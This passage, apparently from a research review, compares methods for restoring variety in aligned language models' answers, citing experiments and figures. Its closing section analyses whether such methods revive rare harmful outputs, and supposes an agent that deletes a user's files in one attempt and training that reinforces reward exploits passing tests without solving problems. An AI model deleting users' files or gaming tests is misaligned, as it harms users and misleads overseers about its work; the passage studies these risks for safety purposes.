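Jang and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the prompt did not contain the target. They asked GPT-4o to estimate how people had answered 100 questions from US opinion surveys. When GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, the pooled answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. Asking once for the distribution of answers reduced the distance to 0.22. The VS prompt did about as well as their own prompt, with no statistically significant difference. Here the stated probabilities contained information about public opinion, though a distance of 0.22 is still a large error.

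The survey test supports using stated probabilities as estimates about the world, but it doesn't show that they match a base model's distribution. To measure that distribution, researchers can read an open model's next-token probabilities directly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) cites Hu and Levy's argument that this is more faithful than asking a model about its probabilities. The paper's own study of travel destinations still used stated probabilities because it tested whether a model's answers were stable and consistent, not whether they were accurate.

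### Costs in tokens and quality

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that VS uses more tokens and takes longer than a single answer, but they don't report how much. The amount of extra text depends on how many answers the user needs. Six lists of five stories contain about as much text as 30 separate stories, apart from the probabilities and formatting. But someone who wants a single 200-word story has to generate five, or about 1,000 words, and discard 800 of them.

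The average loss of quality was small. The table shows scores from Claude-3.7-Sonnet, which judged the creative writing.

| Task | Direct | Plain list | VS-Standard | VS-CoT | VS-Multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 | 64.7 | 66.4 |
| Stories | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 59.0 |
| Jokes | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 81.7 |

Plain lists and VS-Standard scored almost the same, so the loss comes mainly from writing several answers at once. Longer lists increased diversity further but lowered quality. On factual questions with many valid answers, precision fell from 1.00 to 0.96 for both kinds of list. On 300 harder questions with one correct answer each, VS-Standard's highest-probability answer was correct 32.9% of the time, compared with 31.0% for a direct request.

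Some models lost much more quality than the average. GPT-4.1-mini's score for stories fell from 50.1 to 43.4 with VS-Standard, while Gemini-2.5-Pro's score stayed at about 66. Llama-3.1-70B lost between six and eight points on all three writing tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to the complicated prompt, which more capable models handle better. This is plausible, but GPT-4.1 also lost about five points on both poems and stories.

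They also report that larger models gain more diversity from VS. Of the three writing tasks, this holds only for poems, where GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro gained an average of 9.6 points with VS-Standard and their smaller versions gained 6.4. Even there, the larger models' lead came entirely from Gemini-2.5-Pro, as GPT-4.1-mini gained more than GPT-4.1. The smaller models gained slightly more on stories (11.4 points against 10.7) and jokes (37.1 against 35.0).

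VS seems to need a model that can follow its format. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tested it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers' program could not read most of the model's lists. VS also did poorly on a version of the model trained to sample more accurately. The paper limits this finding to models of that size, since Zhang and colleagues had tested far larger ones.

### Does a plain request for every answer work as well?

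The most direct challenge to VS is *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), which compared it with a prompt that simply asks for all possible answers. The paper left VS out of its main experiments because it performed about as well as the simpler prompt, or worse. The table shows the percentage of valid answers to simple questions that each prompt found within 100 answers. The researchers placed the instructions either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that the model reads first.

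| Model and placement | All answers | All answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, user's message | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Llama 8B, system prompt | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o, user's message | 92.8 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 76.3 | 77.6 |

Asking for probabilities improved coverage in three of the four comparisons but reduced GPT-4o's coverage by almost six points when the instructions were in the user's message. Moving the instructions from the system prompt to the user's message made a bigger difference for GPT-4o, raising its coverage by 16 points without probabilities and 10 points with them. The original VS prompt, a system prompt, did worse with both models than a plain request in the user's message.

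These were simple questions with a limited set of answers, and Zhang and colleagues also found only a small benefit from the probabilities on such questions. Someone who wants a list of chemical elements or US states can therefore leave the probabilities out. The case for VS is still stronger for poems and stories, where the probabilities added more, but the evidence comes mainly from the original paper's experiments.

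## Which other prompts and sampling settings give more varied answers?

Verbalized sampling gets variety by having a model write several answers in one reply. Other methods produce one answer per reply. Some of these change how each token is sampled, which requires control over the sampling settings or access to the token probabilities. Others change only the prompt, so they work through an ordinary chat interface.

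### Why a higher temperature is a weak remedy

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities at every token, whether the model is choosing an idea or finishing a word. Only a few tokens in a story may lead to a new idea, but an unsuitable token anywhere can spoil the story.

Suppose a model writes a 200-token story and almost always makes the hero a lighthouse keeper. At the position where it chooses the hero's job, one good alternative has a probability of 0.01%. At every position, 50,000 unsuitable tokens share another 0.01%, and one suitable token has nearly all the remaining probability.

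| Temperature | Good alternative | Unsuitable token, at each step | Stories with no unsuitable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 98% |
| 1.2 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 7% | almost none |

Flattening the token distribution multiplies the smallest probabilities by the largest factors, so unsuitable tokens gain proportionally more than tokens that would introduce a good new idea. As the distribution gets flatter, most stories therefore contain errors long before the new idea becomes common. Samplers that discard very unlikely tokens reduce these errors, but they may also discard the new idea.

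Even when errors aren't a problem, a higher temperature may not be enough. In *SimpleStrat*, Wong, Orlovskiy and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o 100 times at each of several temperatures to name one of the Great Lakes. It mostly answered Lake Erie. At a temperature of 1.5, it named Lake Huron once and never named Lake Ontario.

### Excluding the likeliest tokens

XTC (exclude top choices) changes the probabilities only when at least two candidates for the next token have a probability above a threshold, such as 10%. In that case, with a set probability, it removes all of these candidates except the least likely and rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens.

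Suppose a model is about to name a grey cat and gives "Smoky" 50%, "Ash" 25% and "Misty" 12%, with the other 13% spread thinly over many tokens. XTC removes "Smoky" and "Ash", which raises "Misty" to 48%. If "Smoky" had more than 90%, no other token could reach the 10% threshold and XTC would do nothing. XTC therefore leaves most spelling and required formatting unchanged.

The low-probability tokens also gain, with their combined probability rising from 13% to 52%, and some of them may be unsuitable. XTC therefore works better after a sampler that removes very unlikely tokens, as Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) found in *XTC* when they combined the method with min-p.

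The paper also compares XTC with temperature on IFEval, using Llama 3.3 70B. A temperature of 1.15 and a medium XTC setting both raised the share of distinct two-word sequences by about 14%. Accuracy fell from 81.2% to 72.4% with the higher temperature, but only to 79.5% with XTC. The paper gives no error margins for these scores.

XTC's advantage is less clear for variety of meaning. The table shows results for Gemma 3 27B on creative prompts. The medium setting has a 10% threshold and applies XTC half the time when it can be used, while the strong setting has a 5% threshold and applies it three-quarters of the time.

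| Sampling | Distinct two-word sequences | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 | 0.609 | 0.291 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 0.742 | 0.356 |
| XTC, medium | 0.658 | 0.293 |
| XTC, strong | 0.770 | 0.352 |
| Temperature 1.3 and strong XTC | 0.841 | 0.448 |

Medium XTC makes the wording more varied but hardly changes the embedding distance. Strong XTC gives the same embedding distance as a temperature of 1.3, with slightly more varied wording.

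In a blind comparison, 150 paid raters judged pairs of responses to 100 writing prompts, one from XTC and one from ordinary sampling at temperature 1.0. They found the XTC response more creative in 62.3% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 21.0%. XTC won or tied on quality in 84.4%. This is good evidence that XTC makes a single story seem less conventional. It doesn't show that several XTC stories from the same prompt differ more from each other, because the raters saw only one at a time. The study also didn't compare XTC with a higher temperature.

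An independent replication would help, because the paper's first author invented XTC and some of the paper's figures disagree. For example, two tables give the same setting scores of 0.689 and 0.673 for two-word variety on the same model and prompts. XTC suits open-ended writing better than exact tasks. On code, Weidmann and colleagues found that results got significantly worse once XTC acted more than 15% of the time. XTC needs the full token probabilities, so it mainly suits people who run open models themselves. Several popular programs for running these models already include it.

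### Asking for diverse perspectives

The simplest prompt in this group adds "answer from diverse perspectives" to a question. Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Growing a Tail* on older models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3. They asked each model ten times for three influential people from the nineteenth century, and did the same for television series and cities worth visiting. The table shows the average number of distinct items out of about 30 for the six models whose temperature they could set.

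| Condition | People | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Temperature 0.3, perspectives prompt | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| Temperature 1.0, perspectives prompt | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Ten people on X | 25 | 27 |

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased variety more than changing the prompt did, and doing both increased it most. But a temperature of 0.3 sharpens a model's distribution, so raising it to 1.0 only undoes that sharpening. This experiment doesn't show what happens above 1.0, where errors become more common.

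The share of women among the nineteenth-century figures also rose, from 17% at first to 30% with both changes. The human comparison is less informative, because it compares ten different people with one model asked ten times. The people also replied in a public thread, where they could see earlier answers and avoid repeating them.

With the perspectives prompt, the model picks the perspectives and may pick the same ones each time. A user can instead name a persona, such as a historian from Brazil, or have a program draw one at random from a list.

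### Dividing up the possible answers

SimpleStrat also makes a random choice outside the model, but the model generates the options. It first proposes ways to divide the possible answers into roughly equal groups. For US states, these might be east or west of the Mississippi, and north or south of the Missouri Compromise line. The model then estimates the share of answers on each side of each division. A program picks a side of each division at random, using these shares as probabilities, and adds the result to the prompt, so the model has to name, say, a state in the south-east.

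SimpleStrat works even when the model almost always gives the same answer. Wong and colleagues report that GPT-4 gave California 87% of the probability when they asked it to name a state. If a model always names the same state within each of four equally likely regions, SimpleStrat still yields four states, each 25% of the time. Getting more than four states requires finer divisions or some variety within each region.

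The program multiplies the shares as if the divisions were independent, which can cause mistakes. For example, of the five Great Lakes, only Lake Michigan lies entirely within the US, and only Lake Ontario doesn't border the state of Michigan. Multiplying the two one-fifth shares gives a 4% chance of asking for a lake that fits both descriptions, but no such lake exists.

Wong and colleagues tested SimpleStrat on CoverageQA, their set of questions with many equally good answers. With GPT-4o and 100 samples per question, it raised the share of valid answers found by about 0.2 on handwritten questions and by up to 0.05 on questions generated from Wikidata. For four Llama 3 models, the exact KL divergence from an even spread over the valid answers fell by an average of 1.14 on the handwritten questions and 0.36 on the generated ones, where it was still above 2.3 for every model. So the method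 helps much more when the answers divide into obvious groups.

SimpleStrat works through a chat interface and even at a temperature of zero. Setting up the divisions takes extra requests, but a program can reuse them for later samples. Users can also inspect and correct the share of answers each division gets, for example to get equal numbers of boys' and girls' names. The tests covered only short answers, so they don't show how well it would divide the possible plots of a story.

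### Steering with random words

In *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, Luo, King and colleagues make random choices with less regard for their meaning. Their program starts each prompt with a phrase containing a random common noun, such as "Related to FOOD", and starts each new sentence of the reply with the first three letters of a random common word. Given "FOOD" and "Pas" and asked for a world history topic, the model might write "Pasta and the silk road". With "SKY" and "Tib", it might propose Tibetan sky burials.

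The researchers designed this method for people who want hundreds of ideas, and its effect lasts over many requests. They asked GPT-5.1 for five interesting battlefields 1,000 times. Ordinary requests produced 19 different battlefields, all in Europe and America. Requests with random words produced 1,307 from around the world, and the relevance score fell only from 1.00 to 0.98. In a test on 50 brainstorming topics, the random-word requests covered nearly all the groups of ideas that ordinary requests found, while ordinary requests covered only 30–40% of the groups that random-word requests found.

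This is strong evidence of greater variety, but relevance is a low standard for quality. A party idea can be relevant and still be dull or impractical. Luo and colleagues leave each user to judge quality. They correct the output's grammar but not its facts, because correcting facts can turn unusual answers back into conventional ones. A historian who asks for a list of battlefields would therefore need to check it for errors.

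The method works best with an interface that lets a program write the start of the model's reply. In ordinary chat, users can prompt the model to act as if it had such an interface, which gives a smaller but substantial gain.

### Choosing with a random string

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model to write a random string and then use it to choose its answer, which requires no outside program. Models often make the choice by adding up the characters' numerical codes and taking the remainder after division.

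Suppose the options are rock (0), paper (1) and scissors (2), and the model writes "k7Q". The ASCII codes for these characters are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, so the model plays rock. If the string were "k7R", the sum would be 244, the remainder would be 1 and the model would play paper.

The model can also use the same string to choose with uneven odds. For 10% rock, 20% paper and 70% scissors, it can divide the number it gets from the string by 10 and play rock for a remainder of 0, paper for 1 or 2, and scissors for 3 to 9. If the number is 243, the remainder is 3, so it plays scissors.

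Models have favorite characters, but adding several together mostly cancels this bias. Let $M$ be the number of options and $d_i$ the total variation distance between the $i$-th character's remainders and an even spread. If $M$ is prime and the characters are independent, the final choice differs from an even spread by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{n}2d_i$$

Suppose there are three options, and the three possible remainders for each character have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Then $d_i$ is 1/6 and each factor is 1/3, so the bound is 0.24 for one character and 0.003 for five. Real models don't choose characters independently, but Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for dependent characters when the model combines them using a randomly chosen hash function.

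The string works better than a high temperature because it puts the randomness in a part of the reply where almost any character will do, and the model can still write the answer at its normal temperature.

The table shows the total variation distance from the target distribution over 100 separate requests. One task was a biased coin with probabilities of 30% and 70%. In the other, one of nine options had a probability of 36% and the rest had 8% each. Even a proper random number generator doesn't score zero with only 100 draws.

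| Model | Coin, ordinary prompt | Coin, random string | Nine options, ordinary prompt | Nine options, random string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| Random number generator | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.128 | 0.128 |

The two reasoning models come close to matching the random number generator, and GPT-4o improves a lot. In rock-paper-scissors against ten programs built to exploit patterns, a model using the string roughly broke even. It lost more when it was only trying to play randomly, without the string.

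The method can fail if the model takes shortcuts or is bad at arithmetic. QwQ-32B began 947 of 1,000 strings with a 7, and in 50 replies it used only the first character to choose heads or tails, which made tails too common. For Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from a fair coin was about five times as high with the string as without it. With DeepSeek-R1, strings of about 24 characters worked best, probably because longer ones led to arithmetic errors.

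For open-ended requests, the model usually lists some candidates and uses the string to pick one, much like drawing at random from a plain list. For creative writing, it more often makes a template and fills in the details using different parts of the string. The method isn't suited to questions with a single right answer.

### Results on NoveltyBench

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested some of these methods on a common set of prompts that call for varied answers, such as a request to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. They found that 20 leading models gave much less varied answers than human writers, and that larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family.

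The benchmark counts different answers and also gives a utility score. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this score is based on a hypothetical user who looks at the answers in order and may stop after any of them. If the user has an 80% chance of continuing after each answer, they have a 64% chance of seeing the third.

Misaki and Akiba collected eight answers to each prompt from DeepSeek-R1. The ordinary prompt already asked for a different answer each time.

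| Method | Different answers out of 8 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, temperature 0.6 | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Ordinary prompt, temperature 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 5.63 | 5.57 |
| Random string supplied by a program | 6.00 | 5.76 |
| String Seed of Thought | 6.19 | 5.92 |

String Seed of Thought gives the most variety, but a temperature of 1.0 has slightly higher utility. A random string generated by a program does nearly as well, so most of the gain comes from having random text. The comparison doesn't include temperatures above 1.0 or verbalized sampling.

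Luo and colleagues compared their random words with verbalized sampling on NoveltyBench, but they used five answers per prompt and their own way of grouping them, so their results can't be compared with the counts for DeepSeek-R1. All five answers differed on 95% of prompts with random words, 85% with verbalized sampling and 15% with ordinary requests to GPT-5.1. Human answers all differed on 82% of prompts, so both methods were more varied than people on this measure, and a higher score may not make the answers more useful.

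## Is the base model's variety still present in the aligned model?

Alignment training could reduce variety by suppressing alternative answers or by erasing them. Suppose a base model asked to name a grey cat often answers "Gravel", and the aligned model never does. If the aligned model produces the name in response to another prompt that doesn't contain it, training only suppressed it. If no such prompt exists, training has erased the name for practical purposes, and recovering it requires new training or the base model's weights.

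Prompting gives some evidence that alignment suppresses the base model's variety rather than erasing it. Verbalized sampling recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity on a poem task with Tulu-3, although switching off written reasoning recovered little in Olmo 3. But a failed prompt can't prove that the variety is gone, because a better prompt might recover it. Some researchers have instead put part of the base model back.

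### Restoring a block of layers

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* introduces Selective Layer Restoration (SLR), which copies the base model's weights back into one block of consecutive layers in an aligned model. SLR requires no training, and the resulting model takes no more compute to run than the original.

The researchers choose the block with a simple task, such as writing a random integer from 0 to 5 and nothing else. They read the hybrid's probabilities for the first token directly, so they don't need to sample. If $V$ is the set of valid answers and $p(v)$ is the probability of answer $v$, the quality and diversity scores are

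$$Q=\sum_{v\in V}p(v),\qquad D=-\sum_{v\in V}\frac{p(v)}{Q}\log\frac{p(v)}{Q}$$

A model that answers "3" 90% of the time, "4" 8% of the time and "Sure" the other 2% of the time has a quality of 0.98 and a diversity of 0.28. An even spread over the six digits would have a diversity of 1.79.

The search averages these scores over 40 prompts for every possible block, which takes 30 minutes to an hour on one GPU. It discards any hybrid whose quality is below 90% of the aligned model's, then picks the most diverse one left. The researchers used the chosen block for every later test. The table shows the results on the 40 factual questions from the verbalized sampling experiments, with 128 samples per question. Layer numbers start at 0.

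| Model | Restored layers | Valid answers found, before and after | Precision, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12–17 | 20%, 46% | 98.6%, 96.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12–27 | 9%, 23% | 99.9%, 97.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17–27 | 10%, 31% | 99.4%, 97.8% |

On jokes, poems and stories, SLR raised embedding distance by an average of 42.5%, while a judge model's quality scores fell by 2.1%. The exact average is doubtful because the results list identical diversity scores for Qwen's poems and stories. In one example, the aligned Llama model produced the same joke about Pavlov's dogs and Schrödinger's cat three times. The hybrid produced it once, then two other well-worn jokes.

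SLR also did much better on GSM8K problems, but the comparison favors it because the researchers used only problems that the aligned model had failed when it always chose the most likely token. If two equally good models each solve half of all problems, but not the same half, the second will look much better on the problems that the first fails. The large gains, such as Gemma's rise in pass@64 from 26% to 84%, are therefore weak evidence of SLR's effect on problems in general.

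### What restored weights can show

The position of the restored layers matters. Restoring Llama's first six layers left the share of valid answers found at 20%. Restoring its last six raised the share to 27% but cut precision to 90%. Restoring six middle layers did better on both measures than restoring the last six, so the narrowing seems to depend heavily on changes in the middle layers.

The same check on Qwen has an error. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, so its last 16 are layers 12 to 27, the same block selected by SLR. The two hybrids should therefore be identical, but their reported precisions are 69.5% and 97.8%.

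Even without this error, SLR couldn't show that the aligned model had kept the base model's variety, because that variety may come from the restored layers. It does show that Llama's other layers, which keep their aligned weights, can still turn the restored layers' output into many different valid answers, so the damage isn't spread evenly through the model.

On the factual questions, verbalized sampling alone found 37% of the valid answers with Llama, SLR alone found 46%, and the two together found 64%. These results are consistent with alignment having erased part of the base model's variety, but also with alignment having suppressed variety that a different prompt could recover.

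### Letting both models write one answer

In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) present BACo, a method that switches between a base model and its aligned version during an answer without changing either model. When they sampled ten answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B, the base version gave 8.1 different answers and the aligned version gave 2.6. However, a reward model scored the aligned version higher for quality, at 7.6 against 1.3 for the base version.

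In the best version of BACo, the aligned model writes the next token if its top choice is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model writes the token if the base model's top choice has a probability below a threshold, and the aligned model writes it if not. Suppose the threshold is 30% and the answer has reached the cat's name. If the base model's most likely name has a probability of 20%, the base model writes the name, and the aligned model can then finish the sentence. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the answer. The models switch only between words, to avoid garbled spellings.

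Wang and colleagues plotted diversity against quality for a range of settings and measured the area under each method's curve. Averaged over 22 pairs of measures, BACo scored 0.40, the aligned model at different temperatures scored 0.19, and Nudging, an earlier method that inserts some of an aligned model's tokens into a base model's text, scored 0.26. The aligned model supplied more of the best individual tradeoffs than BACo (39% against 33%), but BACo supplied more on measures of meaning (41% against 29%).

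The variety comes from the base model. When Wang and colleagues applied BACo's switching rule to two aligned models, the area on NoveltyBench was 0.01, compared with 0.47 for BACo itself. The switching rule matters less, since choosing between the base and aligned models at random scored 0.45. However, random switching did worse on some measures of meaning, so part of its variety was probably only in the wording.

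In BACo, the base model contributes most at the start of an answer and less as the answer goes on. This suggests that an aligned model can often develop an idea that it would rarely have started with. It doesn't show that the idea is still available in the aligned model, because the base model supplied it, just as a user could by typing "Gravel" into the prompt.

Human raters also found BACo's answers more varied than the aligned model's, on 79% of NoveltyBench prompts and 64% of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Although the two had nearly equal reward-model scores in this comparison, raters gave BACo higher quality ratings, 4.0 against 2.8 out of 5 on NoveltyBench. When the threshold strongly favored the base model, answers were more likely to stop too early.

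### Keeping the aligned model's shortlist

Conformative decoding, which Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) present in *Mind the Gap*, gives the base model less freedom. The aligned model first makes a shortlist, the smallest set of next tokens that together have at least 95% of its probability. Within that set, the method samples from

$$p(y_t)\propto p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)^{\gamma}\;p_{\text{base}}(y_t)^{1-\gamma}$$

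Suppose the aligned model gives "Smoky" 90%, "Ash" 6% and "Gravel" 1%, and the base model finds "Smoky" and "Ash" equally likely. Only those two names make the shortlist. With γ = 0.5, the setting in the experiments, "Ash" rises to about 21%, but "Gravel" is impossible however much the base model favors it. If "Smoky" had 95% or more, it would be the only name on the list and the base model would have no effect. (Peeperkorn and colleagues write that a higher γ increases diversity, but in their formula it gives the aligned model more weight.)

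Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the method on five small open models with 53 story prompts from Reddit. In four of the five, it made stories for the same prompt more varied without making them less like human stories. The gains were modest, and in Llama 3.1 8B the variety of wording fell. They suggest that this model had little variety to recover because alignment had reduced it least. Every story also began with a different 20-token opening by a human writer, so the test doesn't cover how models choose an opening, which is where BACo draws most on its base model.

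BACo and conformative decoding both run two models at once, which takes more memory and computing power than SLR. Neither tests what the aligned model could produce alone.

### One long answer instead of several short ones

A model's answers can become less varied without becoming less informative. Suppose a base model answers a contested question "yes" three times and "no" twice, while an aligned model explains both sides every time. The aligned model's verdict never varies, but a reader learns more from one of its answers than from one of the base model's. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) call variety across answers distributional pluralism and a range of views within one answer Overton pluralism. They argue that alignment mostly replaces the first with the second.

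To test this, the researchers sampled five answers per question from the base version of Llama 2 7B and compared them with answers from the chat version. GPT-4 rated how fully the chat answer covered the content of each base answer, and how helpful the base answer was. On 50 open-ended questions, such as how to improve time management, base answers with content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful. A simpler measure based on shared words showed the same pattern.

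A second test used 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects. GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model mostly presented both sides and was much more consistent from one sample to the next.

On the disputed questions, a chat answer was on average 11 times as long as a base answer, and more than twice as long as all five base answers together, so it had far more room to cover different views. Covering both sides also isn't always an improvement, for example on the question of whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, which was one of those used.

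The sampling was also likely to miss rare but useful answers. An idea that appears in 2% of base answers has about a 10% chance of appearing in five samples, and Lake and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which makes rare ideas even rarer. They note that they tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters and two sets of questions. Their argument doesn't extend to requests for a single story or name, where one answer can't combine the alternatives.

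Karouzos and colleagues reply that quality control explains only part of the lost diversity, since on several tasks the correct answers also became more alike. On PRISM's contested questions, the finished Think model's answers had moved closer together in embedding space, but a classifier found that they still often contradicted each other. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't determine whether the model was expressing several views or was simply inconsistent, so it is hard to tell which views survive.

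### A base model can be narrow too

A base model's variety also depends on the prompt. In *Is Convergence Inevitable*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked three base models, none of which had gone through alignment training, to complete metaphors. With a plain introduction, the Llama 3.1 8B base model compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help.", it chose a river 87% of the time, and the other two models chose a thief 85% and 76% of the time.

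Some of the variety that alignment seems to remove may therefore come from the base model's uncertainty about what kind of text it is continuing. Alignment removes that uncertainty by making the model always write as an assistant, and a base model that writes as an assistant can already give a narrow range of answers. The effect was weaker for other subjects, such as hope, where the most common comparison made up only about a third of each model's answers.

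Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 1,000 examples. Adding one metaphor that used the model's favorite comparison for a subject raised that comparison's share to between 48% and 92%. One metaphor comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, but repeating an implausible metaphor about time five to seven times did teach it to the model. Their conclusion that SFT can amplify a model's existing preferences but can't introduce new ones is therefore too strong. The favorite comparison also sometimes changed between the base and aligned models, so alignment doesn't always strengthen the base model's preference.

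### Comparing answer frequencies

A diversity score can't show whether the original distribution has returned. Suppose a base model gives the name "Smoky" 40% of the time, "Ash" 30%, "Misty" 20% and "Gravel" 10%. A modified model that reverses these percentages has the same entropy, even though it gives "Gravel" 40% of the time and "Smoky" only 10%.

A direct test would measure the total variation distance between the two models' distributions over valid answers. In this example, the distance is 0.4, because 40% of the probability would have to move to another name. It would be 0 if the aligned model had returned to the base distribution. Counting only valid answers keeps the base model's errors from being counted as variety. For stories, people could sort the texts by plot and rate their quality, then compare how often each plot appears among stories with equal ratings. Human ratings are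 preferable to a reward model's scores, which may differ from readers' judgments.

The test would also need several prompts for the base model, including one in the style of an assistant. If two reasonable prompts give base distributions that are 0.3 apart, a method that comes within 0.3 of either matches the base model about as closely as anyone could expect.

The random-character task from *Not All Layers Need Tuning* would be an easy place to start because it already gives exact probabilities for every valid answer. But the published result tables compare SLR only with the aligned model and other modified versions, not with the base model.

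## Do these methods bring back rare harmful outputs?

If alignment training suppresses answers without erasing them, harmful answers may survive too, and a method that restores variety could make them more common along with the useful ones. Flattening a model's whole distribution has this effect. Methods that spread probability only among good answers can avoid it, but only if their test for a good answer excludes harmful ones. The effect is hard to measure because most safety tests are too small to detect rare harmful answers.

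### What flattening does to a rare harmful answer

A hypothetical example shows how restoring diversity could bring back rare harmful outputs. Suppose an aligned model can either refuse a harmful request or give a harmful answer, and the odds of the harmful answer are one to a million. Doubling the temperature, applied to whole answers rather than individual tokens, takes the square root of these odds, which raises them to one to a thousand. Over 1,000 samples, the chance of at least one harmful answer rises from 0.1% to 63%.

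Even if only one answer in a million is harmful, that matters for a widely used assistant. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that an assistant with this rate would give about one harmful answer a day if it received a million queries a day. At a rate of one in a thousand, it would give about 1,000.

Milder flattening has a much smaller effect. A whole-answer temperature of $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$.

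| Whole-answer temperature | Odds of the harmful answer | Chance of at least one in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 1 to 285,000 | 0.35% |
| 1.2 | 1 to 100,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 to 1,000 | 63% |

The result also depends on how many different texts share the probability. Suppose the one-in-a-million harmful probability is split equally among 10,000 texts, with still only one refusal. Doubling the temperature then raises the harmful texts' combined probability to about 9%. With one harmful text and 100 equally likely refusals, it raises the harmful text's probability to only about one in 10,000. Flattening is therefore riskier for a model that always gives the same stock refusal than for one that varies its refusals.

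### Which methods could raise it?

A method that moves probability only among answers above a quality threshold need not make harmful answers more common, provided its judge scores harmful answers below that threshold. But a reward model trained to score helpfulness may score a detailed answer to a harmful request above a refusal. If a method makes 1,000 accepted answers equally likely and one of them is a harmful answer that the judge wrongly accepted, that answer gets a probability of 0.1%, however rare it was before. The claims below about each training method are inferences from its formula, not results of safety tests.

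Soft Preference Learning (SPL) has no threshold. Its optimum is the DPO optimum at a whole-answer temperature of α/β, so the table above applies to it directly. The settings of 1.1 and 1.2 come from SPL's mathematics experiments, and the setting of 2 comes from its example stories.

SPL also reproduces more of its raters' mistakes than DPO does. Suppose 1% of raters choose a harmful answer over a refusal, and the reference model favors neither. With β = 0.1, DPO turns these 99-to-1 odds of refusal into about $10^{20}$ to 1. SPL turns them into about 9,800 to 1 with α = 0.5 and leaves them unchanged with α = 1, so the model then gives the harmful answer 1% of the time. SPL preserves minority errors on safety for the same reason it preserves minority opinions on contested questions. A developer could flatten the answer distribution only for harmless requests, but would need a reliable way to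 identify those requests.

DivPO's threshold should keep most harmful answers out of its "chosen" set, but it may still let in a rare one that the reward model overrates. DivPO also does less than ordinary DPO to suppress rare harmful answers, because it rejects the most common low-scoring answer instead of the lowest-scoring one.

However, DivPO can only select answers that appear in its samples. If training draws 32 answers to each of 10,000 harmful prompts, and each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, there is a 27% chance that at least one harmful answer appears. Direct selection is therefore a bigger concern for harmful answers that occur about once in a thousand samples than for those that occur once in a million. Training could still make the rarer ones more common indirectly, by teaching the model to prefer unusual answers in general.

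Pass@k objectives raise a different problem, because only the best attempt in a group counts. Suppose an agent completes a task in five of eight attempts, and in one of the other three it deletes a user's files. Ordinary GRPO gives the harmful attempt an advantage of −1.29, which makes it less likely. Pass@4 training gives it an advantage of zero, because every group of four contains a success. Lowering the harmful attempt's score wouldn't help, since each group's score would still come from its best attempt. The developer would have to penalize harm in each attempt separately.

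Pass@k training may also reinforce reward exploits, which are attempts that pass the automated tests without solving the problem. Suppose 0.1% of attempts at any programming problem are exploits. They would make up about 0.2% of rewarded attempts on a problem the model truly solves half the time, but 50% on a problem it truly solves 0.1% of the time. Pass@k training gives relatively more weight to the harder problem, where a larger share of rewarded attempts are exploits.

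DARLING multiplies quality by distinctness, which can favor a harmful answer over a refusal. Suppose a model gives seven equivalent refusals and one harmful answer. Each refusal has a quality of 0.9 and a distinctness of 1/7, so its reward is 0.13. The harmful answer has a quality of 0.2 and a distinctness of 1, so its reward is 0.2, and training makes it more likely. A safety check that sets the quality of harmful answers to zero would prevent this, but a low score might not. A poorly chosen measure of variety can also reward unwanted behavior, such as the language switching in DARLING's mathematics experiments.

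Verbalized sampling (VS) leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can't permanently make harmful answers more likely. But it prompts the model for several answers at once, and some versions of the prompt specify answers from the tails of the distribution. If each of five answers independently had the same small chance of being harmful as a single answer, the list would be about five times as likely to contain a harmful one. The prompt could also change each answer's chance of being harmful, and that effect has to be measured.

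### The safety test of verbalized sampling

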